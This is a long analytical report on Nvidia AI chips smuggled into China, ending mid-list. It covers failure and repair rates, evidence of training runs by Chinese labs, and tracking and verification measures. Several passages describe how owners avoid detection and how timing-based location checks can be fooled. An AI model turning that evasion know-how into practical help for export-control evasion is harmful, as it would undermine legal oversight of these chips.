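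A similar claim, that AI chips last "three years at the most", has very weak support. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced it to a tweet in which an anonymous investor quoted an anonymous Google employee, whom a research service had probably paid for the interview. The post offers better evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled part, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions within that part still worked, but only a little over 60% of those in the warmest positions did.

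Titan's chips were far less powerful than an H100, so the percentages may not apply to H100s. But the pattern is probably similar, with few failures at first and more later, especially where the cooling is poor. Smuggled chips in a badly cooled room could well fail more often than those in any of the fleets in the table.

A permanent failure rate of 1% to 9% a year seems the most reasonable guess for smuggled chips in a competently run data center. The low end is close to Delta's measured rate, and the high end comes from counting every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 log as a permanent failure.

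### How long a stock of chips lasts

A simple model shows how much repair matters. Suppose an owner starts with N chips, a share f of the working chips fails each year, and a repairer fixes a share r of those. The owner then loses f(1 − r) of the stock each year, and after t years has

N(1 − f(1 − r))^t

chips left. With f = 9% and r = 70%, the yearly loss is 2.7%, and about 92% of the chips remain after three years. With no repair at all, about 75% remain. For Epoch AI's median of 466,000 smuggled chips, the difference is about 78,000 chips.

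The 70% is an assumption, because the Shenzhen shops gave no success rate. It may be too high for newer chips. Delta's operators replaced both H100s because of memory failures, and a dead HBM stack is one of the faults an independent shop is least likely to fix. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, memory accounted for 155 of the 214 interruptions blamed on GPUs. If dead chips followed the same pattern and shops could fix everything except HBM, r would be just under 30%. The four A100s that Delta replaced had failed to start, which a shop is more likely to fix if the cause is a cheap power part.

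The table shows the share of chips still working after three years.

| Chips failing each year | No repair | 30% repaired | 70% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Delta's H100 replacements) | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 3% (Meta's later job) | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 9% (Llama 3 job) | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| 20% (a repair every five years) | 51% | 64% | 83% |
| 50% (a repair every two years) | 13% | 27% | 61% |

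If chips fail as rarely as they did on Delta, an owner who repairs nothing will still have nearly all of them working after three years. Repair becomes important only at a failure rate of around 9%, and it is essential at the failure rates the repair trade reports.

The model assumes that a repaired chip is as good as new and spends no time in the shop. It also keeps f constant, which excludes early failures and the effects of aging. If 15% of chips fail on arrival and shops fix 70% of those, 95.5% enter service. At f = 9%, about 88% of the original stock then remains after three years, compared with 92% if no chips fail on arrival. With the same early failures but no repair, 64% remains.

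### Why failures hurt more in groups

AI companies use these chips in groups, and one failure leaves a group incomplete. At a failure rate of 9% a year, an eight-GPU server has about a 47% chance (0.91^8) of finishing the year with all eight working. At 3% the chance is 78%, and at Delta's 0.8% it is 94%. A server with seven working GPUs can still do useful work, such as running smaller models, but engineers normally set up large training jobs for eight GPUs per server.

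Transient faults also interrupt large jobs far more often. Kokolis and colleagues found that on the more failure-prone of Meta's two research clusters, a job on eight A100s ran for an average of 47.7 days before a hardware failure, while a job on 1,024 ran for 7.9 hours. Each failure sends the whole job back to its last saved copy. Owners need software that restarts jobs automatically, which they can write without Nvidia's help.

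When GPUs fail permanently, an owner can move working ones between servers. If 9% of the 8,000 GPUs in 1,000 servers fail in the first year and none are repaired, about 7,280 GPUs survive, but only about 470 servers still have all eight. If the owner strips about 90 of the damaged servers for parts, the other 910 can all be complete, which reduces the loss from 53% of the servers to 9%. The modules have to be the same model, and every swap carries some risk of damage, but the job requires no soldering.

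Pooling also makes spares cheaper. Suppose a broken module takes a month to come back from the shop, and the owner wants a 95% chance of having enough spares at any time. At f = 9%, the numbers come out roughly like this:

- An owner of one server needs one spare module, which adds 12.5% to the number of GPUs.
- An owner of ten servers needs two, or 2.5%.
- An owner of 1,000 servers needs about 73, or 0.9%.

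This assumes failures are independent. A power surge or a bad batch of boards would break many modules at once, and a large owner would then need more spares.

In practice, operators keep more spares because they also need to cover servers that are out for only a few hours. The B200 cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use. Cui and colleagues used Delta's error rates to simulate a month-long job on 608 H100s. They found that the job needed about 5% extra GPUs if recovery from a failure took 2.2 hours, but only 2% if it took five minutes. Free or cheap planning tools may help with such estimates. *AIReSim* (2026), for example, describes a simulator that calculates how many spares a cluster needs for a given failure rate and recovery time.

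Repairs can be slow outside the gray market too. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 accelerators where repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside company that serviced the chips. The cluster's users kept machines in reserve to protect their large jobs. A gray-market owner with a few spares and a good repair shop nearby could conceivably return to full capacity sooner than such a cluster.

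Faults also cluster in a few machines. On the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, often because it had become slow. A lawful owner can ask the maker to deal with such a machine, but an unsupported owner may do best to test each of its GPUs elsewhere and then strip it for parts.

### Is there enough repair capacity?

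Of the two Shenzhen shops, one said it could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and the other up to 200. They said about a dozen firms were in the business. Twelve firms that each repaired 200 to 500 chips a month would repair 28,800 to 72,000 a year, or about 6% to 15% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate.

| Chips failing each year | Repairs needed per year | Could the dozen firms keep up? |
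|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | About 3,700 | Yes, easily |
| 3% | About 14,000 | Yes |
| 9% | About 42,000 | Only if they average about 290 repairs a month each |
| 20% | About 93,000 | No |
| 50% | About 233,000 | No |

These figures are generous to the repairers. They extrapolate from two firms to twelve, and those two may have talked to Reuters because they were the biggest. The two alone could repair 8,400 chips a year, or 1.8% of the total. If the other ten managed only 50 a month each, all twelve could repair 14,400 a year, or about 3%. The quoted volumes are also maximums, and the shops spend part of their time on legally bought chips, such as old A100s. The stock of smuggled chips is uncertain too. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval, the twelve firms' estimated capacity ranges from 3% to 34% of that stock.

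But total repair capacity may be higher than the shops' figures. Those figures date from July 2025, when the larger shop had been repairing AI chips for less than a year, and the trade may have grown a lot since. Big owners may also do simple repairs themselves.

Repair capacity also limits r in the stock model. At a 9% failure rate, the lower estimate of 28,800 repairs would cover 69% of the broken chips, close to the 70% assumed above. At a 20% failure rate, the dozen firms could repair between 31% and 77% of them, and at 50%, no more than 31%. The bottom-right figure in the stock table, where 61% of chips survive even though half fail each year, would therefore require a much bigger repair trade than Reuters described.

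Demand for repairs has probably not peaked. Most smuggled chips arrived in 2024 and 2025, so few have reached the age when repairers expect problems. If each of the 466,000 chips needed one repair between its second and fifth year, demand would reach about 150,000 repairs a year around 2028, at least twice what the dozen firms could handle in 2025. Some owners won't repair their chips by then, because newer chips will have made an old H100 less valuable.

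A shortage of technicians is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At two hours per repair, even 150,000 repairs a year would take only about 150 people, so repair shops can probably expand fast enough to deal with bad connectors, power parts and solder joints. Dead HBM is a harder problem, because fixing it requires a working package from another chip. Unless smugglers kept bringing in more chips, the number of usable ones would fall gradually as their memory failed.

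## Have smuggled chips been made into working training clusters?

Smuggled chips have probably been made into working training clusters, though nobody has published proof. The best-supported case is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose AI models shook financial markets in early 2025. Anonymous sources say it trained a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, and a US official has said much the same. A cluster that size can train a very good model, but it would have only 1% to 2% of the computing power that the American company xAI had at the end of 2025.

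The evidence that chips have reached a data center or been switched on is stronger than the evidence that they have been used for large training runs. Loan documents place Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, but they don't show that anyone has switched it on. Monitoring software has detected B300s running on a Chinese network, but it didn't show what they were doing. The evidence for large training runs consists of claims from anonymous sources, claims from officials who gave no proof, and traces in the finished models that can't show which country the chips were in.

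### A rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to the story, which The Business Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The rack's serial number appeared in documents that reached Chinese regulators that month.

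Bloomberg's reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, but said that the company complies with the law. A serial number traced to a known manufacturer is much better evidence than a trader's photograph. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that it had only ordinary commercial ties to Megaspeed.

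The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200s, which would be 256 chips if each server held eight.

Smugglers can move a GB300 rack in parts, because its servers slide out as trays. An assembled rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. It is unclear how this rack got to Shanghai.

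The loan documents don't show that the rack has ever run. A bank only needs to know that its collateral exists and would sell. At about $45,000 per GB300 chip, the average in Megaspeed's import records, 72 chips would cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of what Shuoyao borrowed. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets too. If it didn't, the bank valued the rack at more than $190,000 per chip, which is conceivable when an H200 costs over $110,000 on the gray market. A bank that lent on those terms must have expected that another Chinese company could use the rack.

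It is also not certain that the rack was smuggled. Exporting Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence, and nobody has reported one being granted. President Trump has said he doesn't want the chips to go there. A licence is therefore very unlikely, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

### B300s on China Telecom's network

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300 chips through monitoring systems connected to the network of state-owned China Telecom, Liu reported in The Information (*Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*). The systems ran DCGM Exporter, which lets operators monitor their GPUs by passing on readings from DCGM, Nvidia's everyday testing tool. Anyone could access it without a password, according to *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), a Hungarian summary by HardverFokusz.hu.

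This is better evidence of working chips than a loan document. DCGM Exporter normally gets its readings through Nvidia's driver, so the servers must have been on, with a driver installed that could communicate with the GPUs. But a GPU can report its temperature while idle, and the published accounts don't show how busy these were.

Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. China Telecom also sells connections to other organizations, so the chips may belong to a customer. Thirty-two GPUs would fill four ordinary servers, enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a leading one from scratch. Nvidia dismissed chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", which is a fair description of 32 chips but not of Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips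 amount to about a third of China's AI computing power.

### The DeepSeek account

Citing six people with knowledge of the matter, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. The sources said smugglers had sent the chips to data centers in countries that could legally buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

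The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that the data centers were in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers. Dealers later dismantled the servers, lied to customs about the contents and reassembled them in China. They reportedly used eight-GPU servers because these are easier to move and maintain than racks.

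If this account is right, DeepSeek's chips got some of the maker's support early on, when failures are common in new hardware. Nvidia's partners could find and replace bad chips while the servers were still abroad. Dismantling and shipping would have caused new problems, such as loose connectors, but the people who rebuilt the servers would have known that the parts had recently worked.

Something similar may have happened with an earlier order of H100s. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker who called himself William and arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order, which Epoch AI puts at 2,400 chips, was so big that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

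Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for DeepSeek's supposed "phantom" data centers, adding, "While smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. That reply looks weaker now because three months later, prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, which involved warehouses of replica servers. The case makes the method described in The Information's story much more believable, but it doesn't connect any chips to DeepSeek.

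In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The chips were probably part of a cluster at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, according to the story in Deccan Herald. The official would not say how the government knew this, and did not say how DeepSeek got the chips.

The official's statement adds a location, but it may not be independent evidence. The government could have been relying on some of the same people who spoke to The Information. Washington hasn't sanctioned DeepSeek over the chips either, but that doesn't tell us much. Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, describes a report that the White House held off listing the company to avoid escalating tensions with China. (Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive American technology.)

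### Traces of Blackwell in finished models

The best technical evidence is Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026. DePue found signs of Blackwell hardware in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A program computes these numbers from a starting number called a seed. A GPU divides this work among its cores, so chips with different numbers of cores should arrange the random numbers differently. B200s and B300s have 148 cores, while GB200s and GB300s have 152. Training changes the numbers a great deal but leaves faint traces of the original values. DePue recovered these traces from the companies' published models, then searched for the seed and arrangement that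 reproduced them.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck. DePue measured the matches in sigma, which is how far a result stands above random variation. He calculated that the best match produced by luck alone would reach about 8 sigma, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured AMD chips could in theory leave the same traces, but DePue ruled them out for one DeepSeek model and considers them very unlikely for the others.

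These results make it nearly certain that the companies had access to Blackwells. It is less certain that they used them for the whole training run, because a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on others. That would be odd, though, and the traces match the disclosed hardware in every known case. The US official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its model, but these traces remained.

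DePue also estimated how many chips each training run needed. The table leaves out the sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, because it may be Kimi K3 with some extra training.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number of GPUs (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
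| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation. This doesn't rule out that those companies used smuggled chips, because an H800, which Chinese companies could buy lawfully until late 2023, leaves the same traces as an H100 or H200. The method therefore can't be used to detect whether anyone trained a large model on smuggled Hopper chips, which probably still outnumber the smuggled Blackwells.

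### Did the companies rent the chips abroad?

DePue says the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company could have trained any of these models on rented Blackwells in another country. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also raises this possibility. Renting was generally legal at the time. The US rule against large rentals took effect on 19 November 2026, after all six models had come out.

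Many chips were available to rent. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells going into Malaysian data centers for use by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. That is at least twelve times DePue's best estimate for any single model in the table.

Moonshot almost certainly did some of its training on rented chips. In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers containing GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, and did not make clear whether the servers Moonshot bought were in Thailand or China. A Chinese company needed a licence to own such servers in either country but could usually rent them in Thailand without one. Moonshot also seems to depend heavily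 on foreign data centers. According to The Business Times, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to them.

But Moonshot may have used smuggled chips as well. Three people told The Information that it had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. The Information also reported that Moonshot had turned to two Chinese firms with Blackwells in their own data centers. Neither firm had enough of them, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-GPU servers across data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

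The traces don't fit this account perfectly. Kimi K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks, rather than the B200 or B300 in eight-GPU servers. Moonshot therefore probably started the model on racks, perhaps the ones in Thailand. But a small part of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks earlier, matches the B200 or B300. So Moonshot had access to both kinds of hardware and could have used both for K3.

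A third report further complicates Moonshot's case. In August, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had supplied Moonshot with a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which its sources said were H200s. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal, according to The Next Web. The cluster provided much of the computing power for the Kimi models, according to Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026). If the chips were H200s, they were either outside China or there without a licence, because K3 came out in July and the first licensed H200s reached China only in August. If Alibaba is right, they could be H20s, which it was allowed to buy. If the chips were smuggled, this would be by far the largest known cluster of smuggled chips, but there isn't yet enough evidence to count it.

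Renting is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek. The Information's sources and the US official both said its Blackwells were in China, and there appears to be no comparable report of it renting them abroad. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also matches the kind of chip in eight-GPU servers, as we would expect from the smuggling account, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't. Either DeepSeek also had racks in China, as Shuoyao apparently did, or it started that model somewhere else.

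DeepSeek therefore seems more likely than not to have used smuggled chips in China for at least part of its V4 training. The evidence on Moonshot best fits a mixture of rented and smuggled chips. There is no good public account of where MiniMax and Ant Group got their Blackwells, and they are at least as likely to have rented them as to have used smuggled ones.

### How long it takes to get a cluster running

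Nobody has published how long a Chinese buyer needs to turn a delivery of smuggled servers into a working cluster, and the known dates allow only a rough guess. In the Supermicro case, smugglers began diverting B200s in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. By early December, DeepSeek was reportedly using several thousand Blackwells. If DeepSeek's chips left the factory no earlier than those in the Supermicro case, installation abroad, dismantling, smuggling and reassembly took at most about eight months in total. But DeepSeek's chips may have come from a different source and left the factory earlier.

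Reassembly was probably not the slowest part. Four thousand GPUs fill 500 servers. If a small team needed a day to rebuild and test each server, ten teams would finish in about ten working weeks. Engineers would also have to cable the servers together and test them as a group, but they could start with the first servers while others were still arriving.

The gaps between the models' release dates don't show how long either company took to get a new cluster running. MiniMax released a model with Hopper traces in April 2026 and one with Blackwell traces in June, and Ant Group made the same switch between August and October. But DePue assumes that the training runs took two to three months, so both companies had probably begun using Blackwells by the time they released their last Hopper models.

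### How much performance the owners lose

There is no public measurement of this either. The usual measure would be utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. DePue's estimates depend on it through a simple formula:

number of GPUs = 6 × N × T / (P × u × t)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) active for each token (a piece of text), and T is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the utilization, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

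DePue assumed a utilization of 35%. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, an older model, gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048 H800s. So 35% is about right for an experienced Chinese team with an ordinary Hopper cluster. But DePue only assumed it for the Blackwell runs, so the calculation can't show whether DeepSeek got lower utilization on smuggled hardware.

According to the formula, if bad cables and unsolved faults reduced utilization from 35% to 28%, a ten-week run would take twelve and a half weeks, or the owner would need 25% more chips to finish in ten weeks. That would be expensive and inconvenient, but it would not stop a company from training the model. Dead chips would be a smaller problem. If 1% to 9% fail permanently each year, a cluster of 4,000 would lose between about 8 and 70 in ten weeks, few enough to replace from spare servers.

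Moonshot probably lost more efficiency if it did spread one training run over several data centers. GPUs in different buildings exchange results over slower connections, so they have to wait longer or exchange less often. That loss would come from a shortage of chips in any one place, not from the lack of Nvidia's support. Whatever the losses were, the result was still strong. Moonshot said in July that Kimi K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability, The Next Web reported.

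### DeepSeek's cluster beside the largest ones

"Several thousand" Blackwells probably means about 3,000 to 5,000. DePue's best estimates for the two DeepSeek models add up to 3,000 to 4,000, so the two kinds of evidence agree quite well if DeepSeek trained both models at about the same time. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak computing power of an H100, so 3,000 to 5,000 B200s equal roughly 7,000 to 11,500 H100s.

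Meta used more than that in 2024, when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, and its later job ran on about 32,000 GPUs. At the end of 2025, xAI had computing power comparable to 660,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That figure covers everything xAI owned, so the gap between DeepSeek's cluster and xAI's largest single cluster would be somewhat smaller. The leading American companies have kept buying chips since then.

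DeepSeek's cluster would also account for only about 1% of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Most of the others may be in much smaller groups, since vendors described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Many may run finished models for customers instead of training new ones. But a larger training cluster could exist without public evidence. In the Supermicro case, servers that would hold about 16,000 GPUs, enough for roughly four clusters like DeepSeek's, allegedly went to China within a few weeks. The indictment doesn't identify the companies that ended up with the servers.

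## Can the need for updates and service be used to find or disable the chips?

The need for updates and service mostly can't be used to find or disable the chips already in China. An owner who gives up Nvidia's warranty and help from its engineers can run a smuggled chip for years without telling Nvidia its serial number, and Nvidia says its chips contain no tracking hardware or off switch. Checks work better on the companies outside China that officially own the missing chips. A maker could also design future chips to stop working unless they regularly receive permission to run.

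### What each contact could reveal

| Contact with the maker | What it could reveal | How an owner avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Public software downloads | An internet address, but not which chip the file is for | Download from another country or copy someone else's file |
| Firmware behind a customer login | The account holder's name | Get the file from a lawful customer |
| Warranty claim | The chip's serial number and the claimant's address | Use a repair shop |
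| Licensed software | The buyer's name and roughly how many GPUs it has | Use free software on whole GPUs |
| Remote monitoring | Each GPU's identity, condition and rough location | Don't install it |

A warranty claim is the riskiest of these because it would reveal that the chips were diverted. Licensing software reveals less, but Nvidia sells some of its business software by per-GPU subscription (Nvidia, 2025), so an order reveals the approximate size of a cluster. An owner who forgoes support avoids nearly all of these risks.

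Reporters traced the Shanghai rack through loan documents, and Lava found the B300s through exposed monitoring software. Neither of these two recent discoveries of Blackwell hardware in China came from the need for service, and more careful owners could have prevented both.

Software updates are harder to give up. Nvidia could in principle release a driver that sends each GPU's stored serial number to Nvidia, or one that won't run on chips listed as smuggled. There is no public sign that it has done either.

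A driver like that would probably catch few chips. Nvidia would first need to know which serial numbers had gone to China, and it might learn them only after a prosecution. The owner could also keep the old driver, or run the cluster without an internet connection so that nothing could send data back. Because Nvidia signs its firmware, an owner couldn't remove a check hidden in it, but could decline to install that version. Refusing updates would cause more problems over time.

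### Asking for the chips back

American officials have more power over the company that bought the chips than over the company that now has them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS keep a registry of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and tell the owners to send in those chips. An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which is little time to get a smuggled chip back from China.

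A few requests would expose a large diversion. If a share m of a company's chips is missing, the chance that n random requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − m)^n. If Megaspeed really had lost 50,000 of its 136,000 GPUs, five requests would have had a 90% chance of including a missing one. If a company had diverted only 2% of its chips, BIS would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance.

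The company could try to send a fake, so embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. The registry would also have to be accurate, but Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases was reportedly 50,000 too low.

This method can show that chips are gone after smugglers have taken them to China. It doesn't show where they are, and the new owner can keep using them. But it could close down a front company before its next order.

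### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It described the software as an optional service that customers install themselves, mainly to spot overheating and failing parts. Nvidia said the software could read data from GPUs but not change how they work.

Reuters reported that the software also times messages between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, it can use the delays to locate a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet location services do. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that this is precise enough to indicate the country.

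An operator has to take several steps before Nvidia can see anything. The steps in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* are to log in to an Nvidia account, create an enrollment token (a code that links machines to the account), and install a small program called an agent on each server. New machines appear as "Unassigned" until the operator sorts them into groups such as data centers or countries. A dishonest operator could put a machine in the wrong group, so an auditor would need the timing data to check.

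The agent also collects a description of each GPU's firmware and settings, signed with the GPU's own key. Nvidia's servers compare the description with the expected values, daily or on request. The service covers Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia says the signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, which is a Hopper chip, an auditor would have to rely on ordinary data from the operator's own server, which is easier to fake.

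Fleet Intelligence is becoming less voluntary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so they could prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused.

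Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that by November 2025, so the service probably still doesn't cover most of the chips worth watching.

Fleet Intelligence can show that an enrolled chip has stopped reporting, but it won't find a smuggled chip directly, because an owner in Shenzhen has no reason to install the agent. If a Malaysian cloud company enrolled 10,000 GPUs and then sold 2,000 to a smuggler, those 2,000 would stop reporting and the company would have to explain why. Replica servers like those in the Supermicro case couldn't report. A company that diverted its chips before enrolling them would escape this check unless Nvidia compared enrollments with shipments.

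The operator can also disable or remove the agent, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS*, a proposal for chips that check their location by radio. An honest operator's reports can also stop because of a repair or a network fault, so missing reports are a reason to send an inspector but don't prove smuggling.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a broader requirement. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has diverted the chip.

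The bill allows many ways to do this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among them, so the law could lead to automatic location checks or to little more than regular stock-taking. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that operators could prepare for periodic visits and argues that inspectors should come unannounced. The replica servers make that a fair objection, although Commerce could still order surprise inspections under this wording.

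In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called location-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could implement them. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia was by then offering its own location service.

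In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures against China's chip industry. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott's became the last approval the three measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but as of 5 December it had not, and negotiators had yet to publish the final text.

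If the bill passes in December 2026, Commerce's deadline will be in December 2027. The committee's wording also covers transfers within a foreign country, so it would technically apply to a Shenzhen trader reselling an old H100. In practice, nobody there would comply, and the law would mainly affect chips that leave the United States after Commerce writes its rule.

### Timing checks

The best-known way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so each 100 km between the server and the chip adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600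 km away.

An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The bigger weakness is that honest replies also vary, because ordinary networks are slow and unpredictable, so the inspector has to allow some extra time. A smuggler with a fast private line can use that allowance. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the longest line that the smuggler could hide as

d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

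where c is the speed of light in fiber, T is the longest reply time the inspector accepts, and T_min is the fastest honest reply. If honest replies take 5 to 30 milliseconds and the inspector accepts all of them, the smuggler can hide 2,500 km of fiber, almost the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

Timing checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate reported by Voltgrid News. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centers apart. Timing checks also can't show who is renting a chip from abroad.

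Avellar and Grunewald think Nvidia or another chipmaker could introduce such a system in about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In October 2026, $12.5 million would buy about 14 eight-GPU H200 servers on the gray market. The system couldn't locate chips during shipping or storage, because a chip has to be switched on and connected before it can reply.

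Researchers have already built a basic timing check for the H100, so the method doesn't necessarily require new hardware. But the owner has to install the firmware and let the chip connect to the landmark servers. The method therefore suits H100s already in lawful use in, for example, Malaysia, whose owners want to keep BIS's approval. It can't locate an H100 in China if the owner refuses to take part.

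### Signed identity

The secret key is also useful without a timing check. Smugglers can move a sticker with a hair dryer, but they can't easily copy a key from inside a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check printed serial numbers first, then have some chips sign a message while switched on. The signature identifies the chip but not its location, so a remote inspector also needs a timing check.

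Nvidia could use the same system to put some pressure on owners in China. A customer who rents a GPU may want cryptographic proof that it is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. Intel offers a service that checks Nvidia GPUs, and even when the checking program runs locally, it gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If Nvidia withdrew the certificate of a chip it knew was smuggled, the chip would presumably fail the check.

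It would still compute as fast as before, however. A cloud company might lose some cautious customers, but a company that trains models on its own chips doesn't need anyone to vouch for them.

### Chips that need permission to run

None of these checks can stop a chip from working. A chip that needed a licence to run would stop when the licence expired, so an owner who avoided contact with the authorities would lose the use of it. Owners can do without Nvidia's licensed vGPU software, but this lock would be in the hardware.

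Rajaraman and colleagues describe one design in detail. The chip's package contains a mobile-network radio, a circuit for encryption, and a lock that controls whether the processor can compute. Each approved data center has its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company and not by the chips' owner. The process works like this:

1. A regulator, or a company acting for it, sends a random challenge through the cell at an unpredictable time.
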